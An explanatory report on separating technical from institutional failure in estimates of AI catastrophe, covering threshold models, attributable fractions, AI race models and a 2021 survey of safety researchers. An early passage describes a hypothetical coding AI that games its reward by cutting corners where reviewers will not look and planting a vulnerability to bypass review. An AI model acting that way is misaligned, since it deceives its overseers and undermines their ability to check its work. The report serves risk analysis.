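# Separating technical from institutional failure in AI catastrophe estimates

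## What technical failure and institutional failure mean

An AI catastrophe estimate, which people in the field write as p(doom), is the probability a person gives to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) killing everyone or permanently ruining humanity's prospects. AI researchers have shared such estimates for years, but the estimates reached a much larger public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading developers of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists several estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes extinction, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance of things going "really,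 really badly".

A percentage estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe doesn't show what the person expects to go wrong. One person may say 20% because they believe that nobody knows how to control a machine much smarter than its makers, and that decades of research might not change this. Another may think the problem is quite manageable but still say 20%, because they expect competing companies to skip the work needed to control it. These two people would disagree about nearly everything a government might do in response to their estimate.

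### The event and the probability

Existential catastrophe means human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what the future could have been worth. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains why a definition limited to extinction is too narrow. Humanity could survive a nuclear war at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilization, or an oppressive regime could use new technology to take permanent control of the world. Either might be about as bad as extinction. But if the wider definition depends on the value actually lost, people living just after such a takeover could not be sure that an existential catastrophe had occurred, because they could not know whether the takeover was permanent.

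Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. A system that pursues something else is misaligned. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a hypothetical coding system that earns a reward whenever its code is put into use. The system learns to get code accepted, which is not quite the same as writing good code. It takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to look, and once it has wider permissions, it plants a vulnerability that lets it bypass review altogether.

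AI takeover is the extreme case, in which misaligned systems gain lasting control over humanity's future. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a closely related term, "loss of control", to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Takeover and existential catastrophe are different ideas, though people often treat them as the same. Greaves allows that an AI takeover might not be an existential catastrophe if the AI then created large numbers of beings with good lives.

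There are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a frequency, so every p(doom) is a subjective probability. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes this as a measure of how strongly someone believes a proposition, given the evidence they have. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such figures is "really just making a wild guess", as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The same article reports that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability at 99.99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun calls doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

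A policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) uses a die to show how much a single figure can hide. You have seen three of the six faces; one has a star and two are blank. If asked for the probability of a star, you might answer 1/3, since one in three of the faces you have seen has one. If asked how confident the evidence lets you be of a star, you might answer 1/6, because you know of only one face that has one. If asked whether a star could come up, you might answer 4/6, because the three unseen faces could also have stars. The brief calls the 1/6 Belief and the 4/6 Plausibility, and the gap between them is ignorance, which CSET thinks dominates in AI risk. CSET proposes asking experts separately about the evidence for a catastrophe and the evidence against. Splitting an estimate by cause is a different approach. It leaves the ignorance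 in place but shows whether it concerns how hard a technical problem is or how the people facing it behave.

### Two collapsed bridges

In this report, a catastrophe is a technical failure if it would have happened even with careful developers who had a stated amount of time. It is an institutional failure if more care, time or coordination would have prevented it. Both definitions compare the actual world with one in which people behaved better, so both depend on a level of care, meaning the time, money and caution we assume developers have in that better world.

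Bridge failures illustrate the distinction. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940. The official inquiry found it well designed for the static forces that engineers usually considered, including wind, according to Structure magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*. But engineers did not understand how moving air acts on a long, flexible deck, so repeating the usual calculations would not have prevented the collapse. The inquiry concluded that engineers needed to start testing models of suspension bridges in wind tunnels, according to *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* from the state's transportation department (WSDOT).

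Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge collapsed in March 2024 after the container ship Dali struck it. Engineers already had a way to assess the danger. CBS News reported that the national association of state highway officials had issued recommendations for the bridge in 1991 and 2009, and that nobody acted on them. When the federal accident investigator, the NTSB (2025), measured the bridge against the association's guidance, it found that the risk was almost 30 times above the acceptable threshold for a critical bridge.

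Both cases involve technical and institutional failure. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Tacoma Narrows Bridges* reports that the federal funding agency insisted on a cheaper design, and that the very slender deck that resulted went ahead over an engineer's objection. A stiffer, more expensive deck might have stood even though nobody understood the aerodynamics. If more money and caution would have saved the bridge, some of the blame is institutional. In Baltimore, the NTSB traced the collision to a loose signal wire that cut the ship's power. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that an assessment would have enabled Maryland's transportation authority to reduce the risk of collapse, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented the collapse.

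### Four cases

Suppose AI developers build a system powerful enough to take over if it is misaligned. Did they work with the stated level of care? Would that much care have been enough to solve the alignment problem they faced?

| | Careful work would have solved the problem | Careful work would not have solved it |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers were careful** | No catastrophe from misalignment | Technical failure |
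| **Developers rushed** | Institutional failure | Catastrophe that either label could claim |

Developers may cut corners on a safety problem that careful work would not have solved either. On one reading, the resulting catastrophe is a technical failure, because better safety work would not have prevented it. But if being careful includes testing the system, finding it unsafe and leaving it switched off, then care would have prevented the catastrophe and the failure is institutional. An estimate leaves this case unclassified unless it specifies whether "careful" includes the option of stopping. Anyone who expects both a very hard problem and a reckless industry puts much of their probability on this case, so the share they assign to each type of failure depends on how they classify it.

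In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides competence at handling AI risk into safety progress (the ability to build more capable systems safely), risk evaluation (the ability to tell how dangerous the next system will be) and capability restraint (the ability to hold back when it is too dangerous). Developers with good risk evaluation and the power to hold back would not knowingly switch on a system they could not align. A technical failure among careful developers therefore requires, in addition to a hard problem, either that their tests miss the danger or that the stated level of care leaves out the power to stop.

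Carlsmith has his own version of the split. The "problem profile" is the set of technical facts that nature fixes, such as which kinds of training produce AI systems that scheme against their developers. The "competence profile" is the range of problem profiles on which our civilization would avoid disaster, and this part is largely up to us. The two combine as follows:

P(no failure) = Σ P(profile) × P(no failure | profile)

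Here the sum runs over every problem profile we might face, and the bar means "given that we face it". The table is a crude version with only two profiles, whereas real difficulty comes in degrees. Harder profiles take more effort to resolve, so the line between the table's columns shifts with the level of care. Careful developers might fail to solve a problem in two years but solve it in twenty. No one knows how hard the real problem is. Shah and colleagues describe possibilities ranging from current training methods being largely sufficient to effective oversight of superhuman systems being impossible.

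Ordinary vocabulary does not separate technical from institutional failure. In the introduction to his essay series, Carlsmith defines "the alignment problem" as getting safe access to the benefits of superintelligent AI despite incentives to build faster than rivals and the variety of actors who might proceed unsafely. Someone who says that we may fail to solve alignment in that sense has not said whether the failure would come from the science or from the race to build AI.

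### The safety tax

Developers may not use a safety method that works if its safety tax is too high. The safety tax, or alignment tax, is the extra cost, delay or loss of performance that comes with making an AI system safe. Alignment Forum's *Alignment Tax* describes the two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all its usefulness, so developers must choose between an unaligned system and none. For cases in between, the researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between being willing to accept the tax and finding methods that lower it.

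The alignment tax is hard to measure. In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) notes that the concept was popular but had no mathematical definition, and cites experiments in which safety training lowered performance by different amounts on different tasks.

The tax makes the two kinds of failure harder to separate. Suppose a known method would make a system safe but triple its running costs, and every company declines to use it. By the definitions above, this is an institutional failure, because more care would have prevented the catastrophe. But a research group that cut the extra cost to 2% might also have prevented it, without making anyone more careful.

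### Catastrophe without misalignment

An aligned AI system does what its developers intend, even if their intentions are bad. A government could use obedient AI systems to set up the permanent totalitarian regime that Greaves describes, and a terrorist group could use them to design a biological weapon. These are institutional failures in a broad sense, since better laws or security might prevent them. But they belong in a third category, because the four-case table concerns alignment problems and in these cases alignment may have worked perfectly. Some people include such outcomes in their p(doom) and others leave them out, so their totals would differ even if they agreed about haste and the difficulty of alignment.

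Google DeepMind's paper divides the ground differently. Shah and colleagues sort severe harms into four areas:

- **Misuse**: a user instructs the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment**: the AI knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Mistakes**: the AI causes harm without knowing that it will.
- **Structural risks**: harm arises from the interaction of many people, organizations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

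The paper groups harms by the kind of countermeasure that would help, since blocking a hostile user takes different tools from containing a hostile machine. The grouping doesn't depend on how much time the developer had, so a takeover counts as misalignment whether it followed ten years of careful work or a rushed launch. The paper discusses competitive pressure separately, calling for shared standards to prevent a "race to the bottom on safety" and warning that rivalry could push armed forces to deploy AI despite the risk of mistakes. Institutional failure therefore spans several of the paper's risk areas and has no area of its own.

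The paper acknowledges that the areas overlap and do not cover everything. One relevant omission is a developer deliberately using its own AI to seize power. This would be neither misuse nor misalignment, because both require harm against the developer's intent. It would not be a mistake either, and the paper limits structural risks to harms that no human or AI intends, although its examples of those risks include AI making dictatorships more stable.

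### Why people want the split

If most of the danger is institutional, and safe methods exist that companies would rather not pay for, then a law requiring companies to use them could remove much of it. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks AI companies should have to argue for the safety of their systems in at least as much detail as the nuclear and aviation industries do, with a neutral third party certifying the result. If safe methods do not exist yet but would be found given more time, the case is stronger for funding research and slowing AI development in the meantime. For example, a company that is ahead could use its lead to do safety work, though only for as long as the lead lasts. If no realistic amount of time would be enough, the remaining option is to stop short of building the most powerful systems and give up some of their benefits.

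The split also affects whether racing is rational. Carlsmith gives an invented example with two rival countries. If yours builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50%; if the rival does, it is 60%; if neither rushes, it is eventually 10%. You have a reason to race if the rival is racing anyway. But if the rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and winning may well not be worth that. If the 10% were 48% instead, nearly all the danger would be technical, and holding back would reduce the risk by only 2 points.

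Carlsmith nonetheless disagrees with campaigners who would nearly abandon technical work in favor of restraint. A slowdown is meant partly to give alignment research more time, and a badly designed one could obstruct that research. He also worries that international restraint would concentrate control over AI in a few hands. A measure that lowered the risk of takeover by misaligned AI could therefore raise the risk of a permanent dictatorship that uses aligned AI.

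## Why the size of each share depends on the comparison

Two people who agree on how hard alignment is likely to be and how developers are likely to behave should also agree on the total risk of catastrophe. But they may disagree about how much of that risk is technical, because that share depends on the level of care each person uses for comparison. A simple model shows how large this disagreement can be.

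### The threshold model

In a threshold model, a catastrophe occurs when the difficulty of alignment exceeds the effort developers make. Call the difficulty D and the effort E, and measure both on one scale, such as years of careful work. Nobody knows either quantity, so each has several possible values, with a probability for each value. The total risk is

Total risk = P(D > E)

To get the risk under careful effort, replace the uncertain effort E with a fixed level of care, L:

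Risk under careful effort = P(D > L)

The excess risk from haste is what remains:

Excess risk from haste = P(D > E) − P(D > L)

The level of care L affects both shares but not the total.

Some people already argue about AI risk in roughly this way. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo program and P vs. NP (a famous open problem in computer science), to impossible. *How hard a problem is alignment?*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, estimates that making steam engines safe took about 15,000 to 30,000 person-years and that rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. AI safety has had between 3,600 and 27,000 so far. The author guesses that the work is 10% to 20% done and thinks the rest will very likely not be finished before superintelligence arrives, which would mean that D is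 greater than E in the model.

These figures are very loose because the author got them by asking AI models for back-of-the-envelope estimates. Measuring difficulty and effort on one scale also has a weakness, which the estimate for P vs. NP illustrates. That estimate is 6,000 to 60,000 person-years, close to steam engine safety and far below Apollo. But P vs. NP is hard because it seems to need an idea nobody has had, and extra staff or caution may not produce one.

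### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Alignment needs little work (30%), about two careful years (40%) or decades (20%), or it is out of reach (10%). Developers' effort is rushed (60%), careful (30%) or very long (10%). Rushed effort solves only the easiest case. Careful effort also solves the two-year case, and very long effort solves everything except the case that is out of reach. Effort does not depend on difficulty here, so we can multiply the two probabilities to get the risk from each combination, in percentage points:

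| Alignment needs | Rushed effort (60%) | Careful effort (30%) | Very long effort (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little work (30%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two careful years (40%) | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Decades (20%) | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| More than anyone can do (10%) | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The total risk is 52%. If "careful" means two years of work, careful developers fail only when alignment needs decades or is out of reach, which has a probability of 30%. So 30 of the 52 points are technical and 22 are institutional. If "careful" means decades of work, they fail only when alignment is out of reach, so 10 points are technical and 42 are institutional. The same numbers in the table therefore make most of the risk technical under the two-year standard and about four-fifths of it institutional under the decades standard.

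According to the table, two careful years would have prevented only the 24 points in the two-year row, which leaves 28 technical points. The subtraction gives 30 because it holds every developer to exactly two years. The extra two points come from a case that the table counts as safe, in which alignment needs decades and developers spend decades on it. Limited to two years, those developers would fail. The excess risk from haste therefore equals the catastrophes that the standard would prevent minus any that it would cause. If the standard is *at least* two years, the split is 28 technical points and 24 from haste.

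The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a similar dependence in a much more detailed model. Three AI companies race through the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Racing takes them 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, two inputs that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. A common rule that maximized the companies' joint payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If the rule could delay them by at most 12 months, it could cut the chance only to 47%. The excess risk from haste is therefore 69 percentage points compared with the unrestricted rule and 28 compared with the restricted one.

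The worked example also assumes that even rushed developers succeed when alignment is easy. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, expects success if alignment turns out to be trivial or about as hard as the steam engine, although he grants that failure is possible. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* gives an off-the-cuff estimate of a 10% chance of extinction from misalignment, even if alignment is easy and methods that work on weaker systems carry over to superintelligence. It cites Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot's steam vehicle of 1769, which had no brakes because earlier steam devices had never needed them, and which Cugnot allegedly crashed into a wall. In the worked example, a 10% failure rate in the easiest case would add 3 points to the total, all of them institutional if careful developers could avoid such mistakes.

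### Overlapping causes

So far, we have measured the technical share as the risk that remains after removing haste. We could instead start by removing difficulty. If alignment always needed little work, even rushed developers would succeed, and all 52 points would disappear. Removing haste, by the two-year standard, removes 22 points. Difficulty then accounts for 100% of the risk and haste for 42%, so the two shares add up to 142%.

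If developers cause a catastrophe by rushing a problem that takes two years to solve, either more time or an easier problem would have prevented it. The difficulty and the rushing therefore each account for the whole catastrophe, so their shares can add up to more than 100% without an arithmetic error.

Epidemiologists often run into this when they calculate a population attributable fraction, the share of a disease that would disappear if exposure to a risk factor fell to some alternative level. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* gives these fractions for deaths from esophageal cancer worldwide: 39.1% for smoking, 31.8% for alcohol, 19.0% for a diet low in fruit, 18.6% for high body mass index and 7.3% for chewing tobacco. They add up to 115.8% because the same death can count toward more than one figure. For example, a smoker who drinks may die of a cancer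 that neither habit would have caused alone. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, a Canadian study, describes such overlaps as useful because they give health services more choice in how to prevent a disease. Likewise, either better alignment research or slower companies could remove the 24 points in the two-year row.

To make the shares add up, we can remove the causes one at a time and credit each with the further reduction it brings. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* illustrates this method, which Eide and Gefeller proposed, with a study of chronic cough. Smoking accounted for 41.2% of cases, and smoking and dust at work together accounted for 51.2%. If smoking is removed first, dust is credited with the remaining 10.0%. Removing dust first could give a different split, so Eide and Gefeller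 also proposed averaging over every possible order. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide a group's winnings among members whose contributions depend on one another.

For the worked example, with the two-year standard, the calculation is:

| Order of removal | Points credited to difficulty | Points credited to haste |
|---|---|---|
| Haste, then difficulty | 30 | 22 |
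| Difficulty, then haste | 52 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 41 | 11 |

The average is a fair way to assign credit, since the shares add up to the total and nobody has to decide which cause comes first. But the technical share of 41 points doesn't mean that 41 of every 52 catastrophes would have a technical cause, and the 11-point share for haste isn't a prediction of what ending haste, or any other policy, would do. Ending haste would lower the risk by 22 points if alignment stayed as hard as it is, and by nothing if researchers had already made alignment easy.

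Averaging does not remove the dependence on the comparison either. With the decades standard, the average gives 31 points to difficulty and 21 to haste. "Removing difficulty" is also ambiguous. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction* quotes a criticism by Rowe and colleagues that averaged estimates "assume complete elimination of one risk factor", and no research program is likely to eliminate the difficulty of alignment. Suppose a breakthrough turned every harder problem into a two-year problem. On its own, this would remove only 10 points, because rushed developers would still fail. The average would then give 20 points to difficulty and 32 to haste, reversing their ranking.

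If haste accounts for 42% of the risk, it can still have played a part in the other 58%. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes how people have missed this point about breast cancer, taking a figure of about 25% for the major risk factors to imply that the other 75% is unexplained. The article cites a distinction by the epidemiologists Greenland and Robins between excess cases, which would not have occurred without the exposure, and etiologic cases, in which the exposure played a causal role. In the worked example, developers rush in 42 of the 52 points, but two careful years would have prevented only 24 of them. In the other 18, developers rushed, but two careful years would not have solved the problem either.

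Overlap can also occur within the institutional share. In Gan's model, two forces make companies race faster than a common rule would allow. One is the commercial prize, which a company is more likely to win by arriving early. The other is that a catastrophe would hurt all three companies, so each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, while removing it second closes 39%, for an average of 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, these figures fall to 69%, 20% and 44%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger gives the prize, and every other reason to hurry, three times as much weight relative to the danger as it would if it counted all of it.

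### A race in which every team could be safe

The worked example treats effort as independent of difficulty. But if precautions cost a company months, it has more reason to skip them, especially when a rival is close. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early formal model of this pressure. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the model has five quantities:

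- **n** is the number of teams.
- **c** is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ.
- **s** is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- **e** is enmity, from 0 (teams don't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).
- **µ** measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is high, a team gains little by skimping on safety.

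Each team's score is c − s, so taking precautions slows the team down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team also becomes more likely to cause a disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

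s = µ / (en)

If µ is at least en (enmity times the number of teams), the teams choose total safety. With µ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams choose a safety level of s = 1/2, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose s = 1/5, which raises the chance to 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

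| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity never makes the race more dangerous, and having fewer teams usually makes it safer. But when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut precautions and a weak team rarely wins against many others. The race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. If they know everyone's, the leader cuts its precautions unless it is well ahead. Even so, when µ and enmity are both low, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

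By the definitions in the threshold model, every disaster is institutional. Any team could choose s = 1, so the risk under careful effort is zero if careful effort means total safety. Yet the size of the risk depends on µ, which Armstrong and colleagues regard as largely a fact about the technology. With two hostile teams that know nothing about capabilities, the chance of disaster is 75% if µ is 0.5 and zero if µ is 2. A low µ acts like a high safety tax. Every disaster still counts as a result of competition under this comparison, although precautions that slowed teams less would also prevent many of them.

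### When safer technology leads to more risk

Making precautions less burdensome always helps in that model, but its teams can't wait or choose a less powerful system. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) allow both options and find that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk.

Two states compete to use a new military technology. Each state's knowledge starts at level 1 or 2 and has some chance of rising by one level in each period, up to level 3. A state can wait, use the most powerful version that its knowledge allows or, from level 2, use a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt the two of them. States have a reason to wait because the technology is perfectly safe at level 3. Both states would rather lose than suffer a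 disaster, but losing is worse when there is more enmity between them.

In one example, enmity is fairly low (0.3) and one state is a level ahead. What the states do depends on how likely the most powerful version is to cause a disaster each time a state uses it:

- **Below about 17%**, both states always use the most powerful version available to them.
- **Between about 17% and 20%**, the state that is behind waits, and the leader uses the weaker version. If the laggard catches up, both use the most powerful version.
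- **Above about 20%**, both states wait. If the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version.

The overall risk of disaster drops at each of these thresholds as the technology gets more dangerous. Conversely, safety research that cut the danger of each use from 21% to 16% would lead the states to stop waiting and use the most powerful version at every stage, which would raise the overall risk. That risk would fall again only if research reduced the danger of each use further. This is an example of risk compensation, in which people take more risks when each risk becomes smaller.

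The effect depends on whether the states are already holding back. Bitter enemies may already be using the most powerful version, in which case making it safer reduces the risk. Stafford and colleagues therefore don't oppose safety research, but they suggest that scientists should sometimes wait to share results until they can make a powerful technology much safer, or work on a less powerful version that states might use instead. Their results come from a stylized model, and where several equilibria exist, they report the one with the lowest risk. Real competitors might not manage to coordinate on it.

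In the worked example, risk compensation moves the two shares in opposite directions. Suppose a breakthrough turns every problem that needed decades into a two-year problem. By the two-year standard, the risk under careful effort falls from 30% to 10%. If developers behave as before, the total risk falls from 52% to 46%. But suppose the breakthrough makes them complacent, so that the chance of rushed effort rises from 60% to 75% and the chance of careful effort falls from 30% to 15%. The total risk then rises to 55%, of which 45 percentage points are institutional. The breakthrough increases the total risk if it raises the chance of rushed effort above 70%.

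Gan finds a milder version of the effect. If safety research became 25% more productive and companies kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies respond by shifting more computing power to making AI more capable, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the safety gain. Gan's companies are already racing hard, and Stafford and colleagues also expect safety research to help in that situation.

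Falling behind can make a competitor reckless too. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a state that is behind but still has a decent chance of winning will gamble if enmity is high enough, and it may become more cautious if it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence from human participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Falling behind drove them toward unsafe choices. An estimator therefore can't treat recklessness as a fixed trait of a developer.

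### When danger makes developers slow down

A race can speed up when technology is safer and slow down when it is more dangerous. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to advance. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds the threshold, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

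The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to race, which Fudenberg and Koh summarize in one number, the effective hazard. It also depends on α, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β, the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them:

| Effective hazard | What self-interested firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
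| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not unconditional racing |

Pacing means letting capability rise no faster than safety once the firms are level with the threshold. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs for the level of danger are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both firms would be better off if both paced, but each will race if it expects the other to race regardless. A firm that can hide its progress until it deploys a model can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so pacing at these intermediate levels of danger may last only if the rival can respond soon.

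Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. The apparent conflict with Stafford and colleagues arises because the two models represent safety progress differently. In Stafford and colleagues' model, progress makes a risky technology less risky to use, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, it raises the speed at which firms can advance without risk, so they give up less by not racing.

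Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two countries that can either pause or race to build superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and vary how bad each country believes a loss of control would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely. If the perceived harm is great enough, pausing is in each country's own interest. If it is smaller, both may prefer a joint pause but fear the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the laggard races. If it is smaller still, both race. Roussel and colleagues stress that countries act on the danger they perceive, so a hard alignment problem slows developers only if they can tell that it is hard.

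Suppose developers in the worked example can recognize a problem that needs decades. When they face one, the chance of very long effort rises from 10% to 50%, while the chance of rushed effort falls to 30% and of careful effort to 20%. The total risk drops from 52% to 44%. If the standard is exactly two years, 30 of those 44 points are technical, so the technical share rises from 58% to 68%. If the standard is at least two years, only 20 points are technical, and the share falls from 54% to 45%. The share moves in opposite directions because an exact two-year limit would force the most patient developers to hurry.

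## What the 2021 survey of safety researchers asked and found

One way to separate technical from institutional failure is to ask the same people about two causes of catastrophe and compare their answers. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, did something close to this in May 2021. He asked roughly 117 people working on long-term AI risk how likely each of two problems was to make the future drastically worse than it could have been: humanity doing too little safety research, and AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The 44 people who replied gave average estimates of about 30% for too little research and 40% for misaligned AI.

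The respondents' comments show that they included several different things in the 10-point difference. It therefore can't be read simply as an estimate of technical failure, meaning the risk that no amount of research could remove.

### The two questions

The research question was about value lost because humanity does not do enough technical AI safety research. To define "enough", Bensinger's notes told people to compare our future with that of an otherwise similar world that put a huge effort into the research. For example, a technology for emulating human brains might let 10,000 well-managed top researchers work together for what they experience as 200 years, well before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. The example assumes that the technology changes nothing else about the world.

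That effort comes to 2 million researcher-years. It is about 74 times the highest estimate *How hard a problem is alignment?* gives for all AI safety work to date, and more than half its estimate for rocketry up to the end of Apollo.

The misalignment question was about the same loss of value, caused by AI systems not doing, or not optimizing, what the people deploying them wanted or intended. Bensinger included both questions in case the answers were very different. He thought someone might give a lower answer to the research question if they expected misalignment to remain a serious danger even after the huge effort.

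Neither question isolates rushed deployment. The table shows how each question treats five ways of losing most of the future's value:

| What goes wrong | Counts as too little research? | Counts as misalignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody did the research that would have made AI safe | Yes | Yes |
| Developers had a safe method but did not use it | Depends on the reading | Yes |
| Safe systems cost too much to compete | Only if research could have cut the cost | Yes |
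| No amount of research would have been enough | No | Yes |
| AI did what its deployers wanted, with terrible results | Only if research would have helped | No |

The survey does not distinguish mistakes made in haste from the same mistakes made without time pressure. A company in a hurry might skip the research, ignore a safe method or refuse to pay for one.

### Who answered and what they said

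Bensinger sent the survey directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives distributed it at OpenAI, DeepMind, Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Of the 44 people who replied, 28 said they had done a lot of technical safety research and 12 said they had done a lot of governance or strategy work. Two people said both, and six said neither.

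One person gave ranges instead of single numbers, which leaves 43 pairs of answers in the public spreadsheet. The averages vary a great deal by employer:

| Affiliation given | Respondents | Too little research (mean) | Misalignment (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% |
| FHI | 10 | 19% | 27% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 16% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 13% | 21% |
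| None | 16 | 33% | 45% |
| **All** | **43** | **30%** | **40%** |

The groups are tiny, so any row might have looked different if other colleagues had responded. Nobody gave DeepMind as their affiliation. Individual answers to both questions ranged from about 2% to 98%, a much wider spread than the gap between typical answers to the two questions.

The overall median probabilities were 20% for too little research and 30% for misalignment. Of the 43 respondents, 29 gave misalignment the higher probability, five gave too little research the higher probability, and nine gave both the same probability. The 29-to-5 split is unlikely to be due to chance.

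But most respondents saw less of a difference than the averages suggest. The median gap between a person's two answers was only 5 percentage points, and for 25 people the gap was at most 5 points. The average gap was 10 points mainly because 12 people rated misalignment at least 20 points higher. Among the other 31, the average was about 2 points. Those 12 people account for most of the apparent technical residue, so what they meant by their answers matters a lot.

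### What the gap contains

Many respondents explained their numbers. These seven comments, in paraphrase, bear most directly on the gap:

| Affiliation | Too little research | Misalignment | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 26% | 66% | Developers may apply a solution poorly or not at all; alignment may always reduce capability, so that competition leads to doom; or alignment may be impossible |
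| FHI | 10% | 12% | The people who build AGI may not follow the research |
| Open Philanthropy | 20% | 50% | Work on deployment is important and is not technical research |
| Open Philanthropy | 15% | 50% | Human preferences may be too incoherent for any robust success |
| OpenAI | 15% | 30% | Researchers may hand over a blueprint that developers then ignore |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 68% | 63% | Too little research includes cases where others fail to apply it |
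| None | 25% | 30% | A world that paused for so much research could avoid most of the risk |

The MIRI respondent attributed a gap of 40 points to three different failures. If developers ignore a solution that works, the failure is institutional. If alignment is impossible, the failure is technical, unless careful developers would have stopped. If safe systems can't compete, the classification depends on whether more restraint or a lower safety tax would have solved the problem. The survey provides no way to divide the 40 points among these failures.

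Respondents also disagreed about where to count developers' failure to apply safety research. A respondent at FHI gave misalignment the higher number partly because developers might not follow the research. The Berkeley respondent counted such failures under too little research, which raised that number instead. Two people who expected the same negligence from developers could therefore report different gaps between the two estimates.

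Competition caused a similar problem. The respondent who gave 25% and 30% reasoned that a civilization willing to pause for the huge research effort must also be willing to give up some competitiveness. The comparison world would then have less haste as well as more research, although Bensinger had asked people to hold everything else fixed. Another respondent was unsure how to treat this, because a world that worked so hard on technical safety would probably work harder on governance too.

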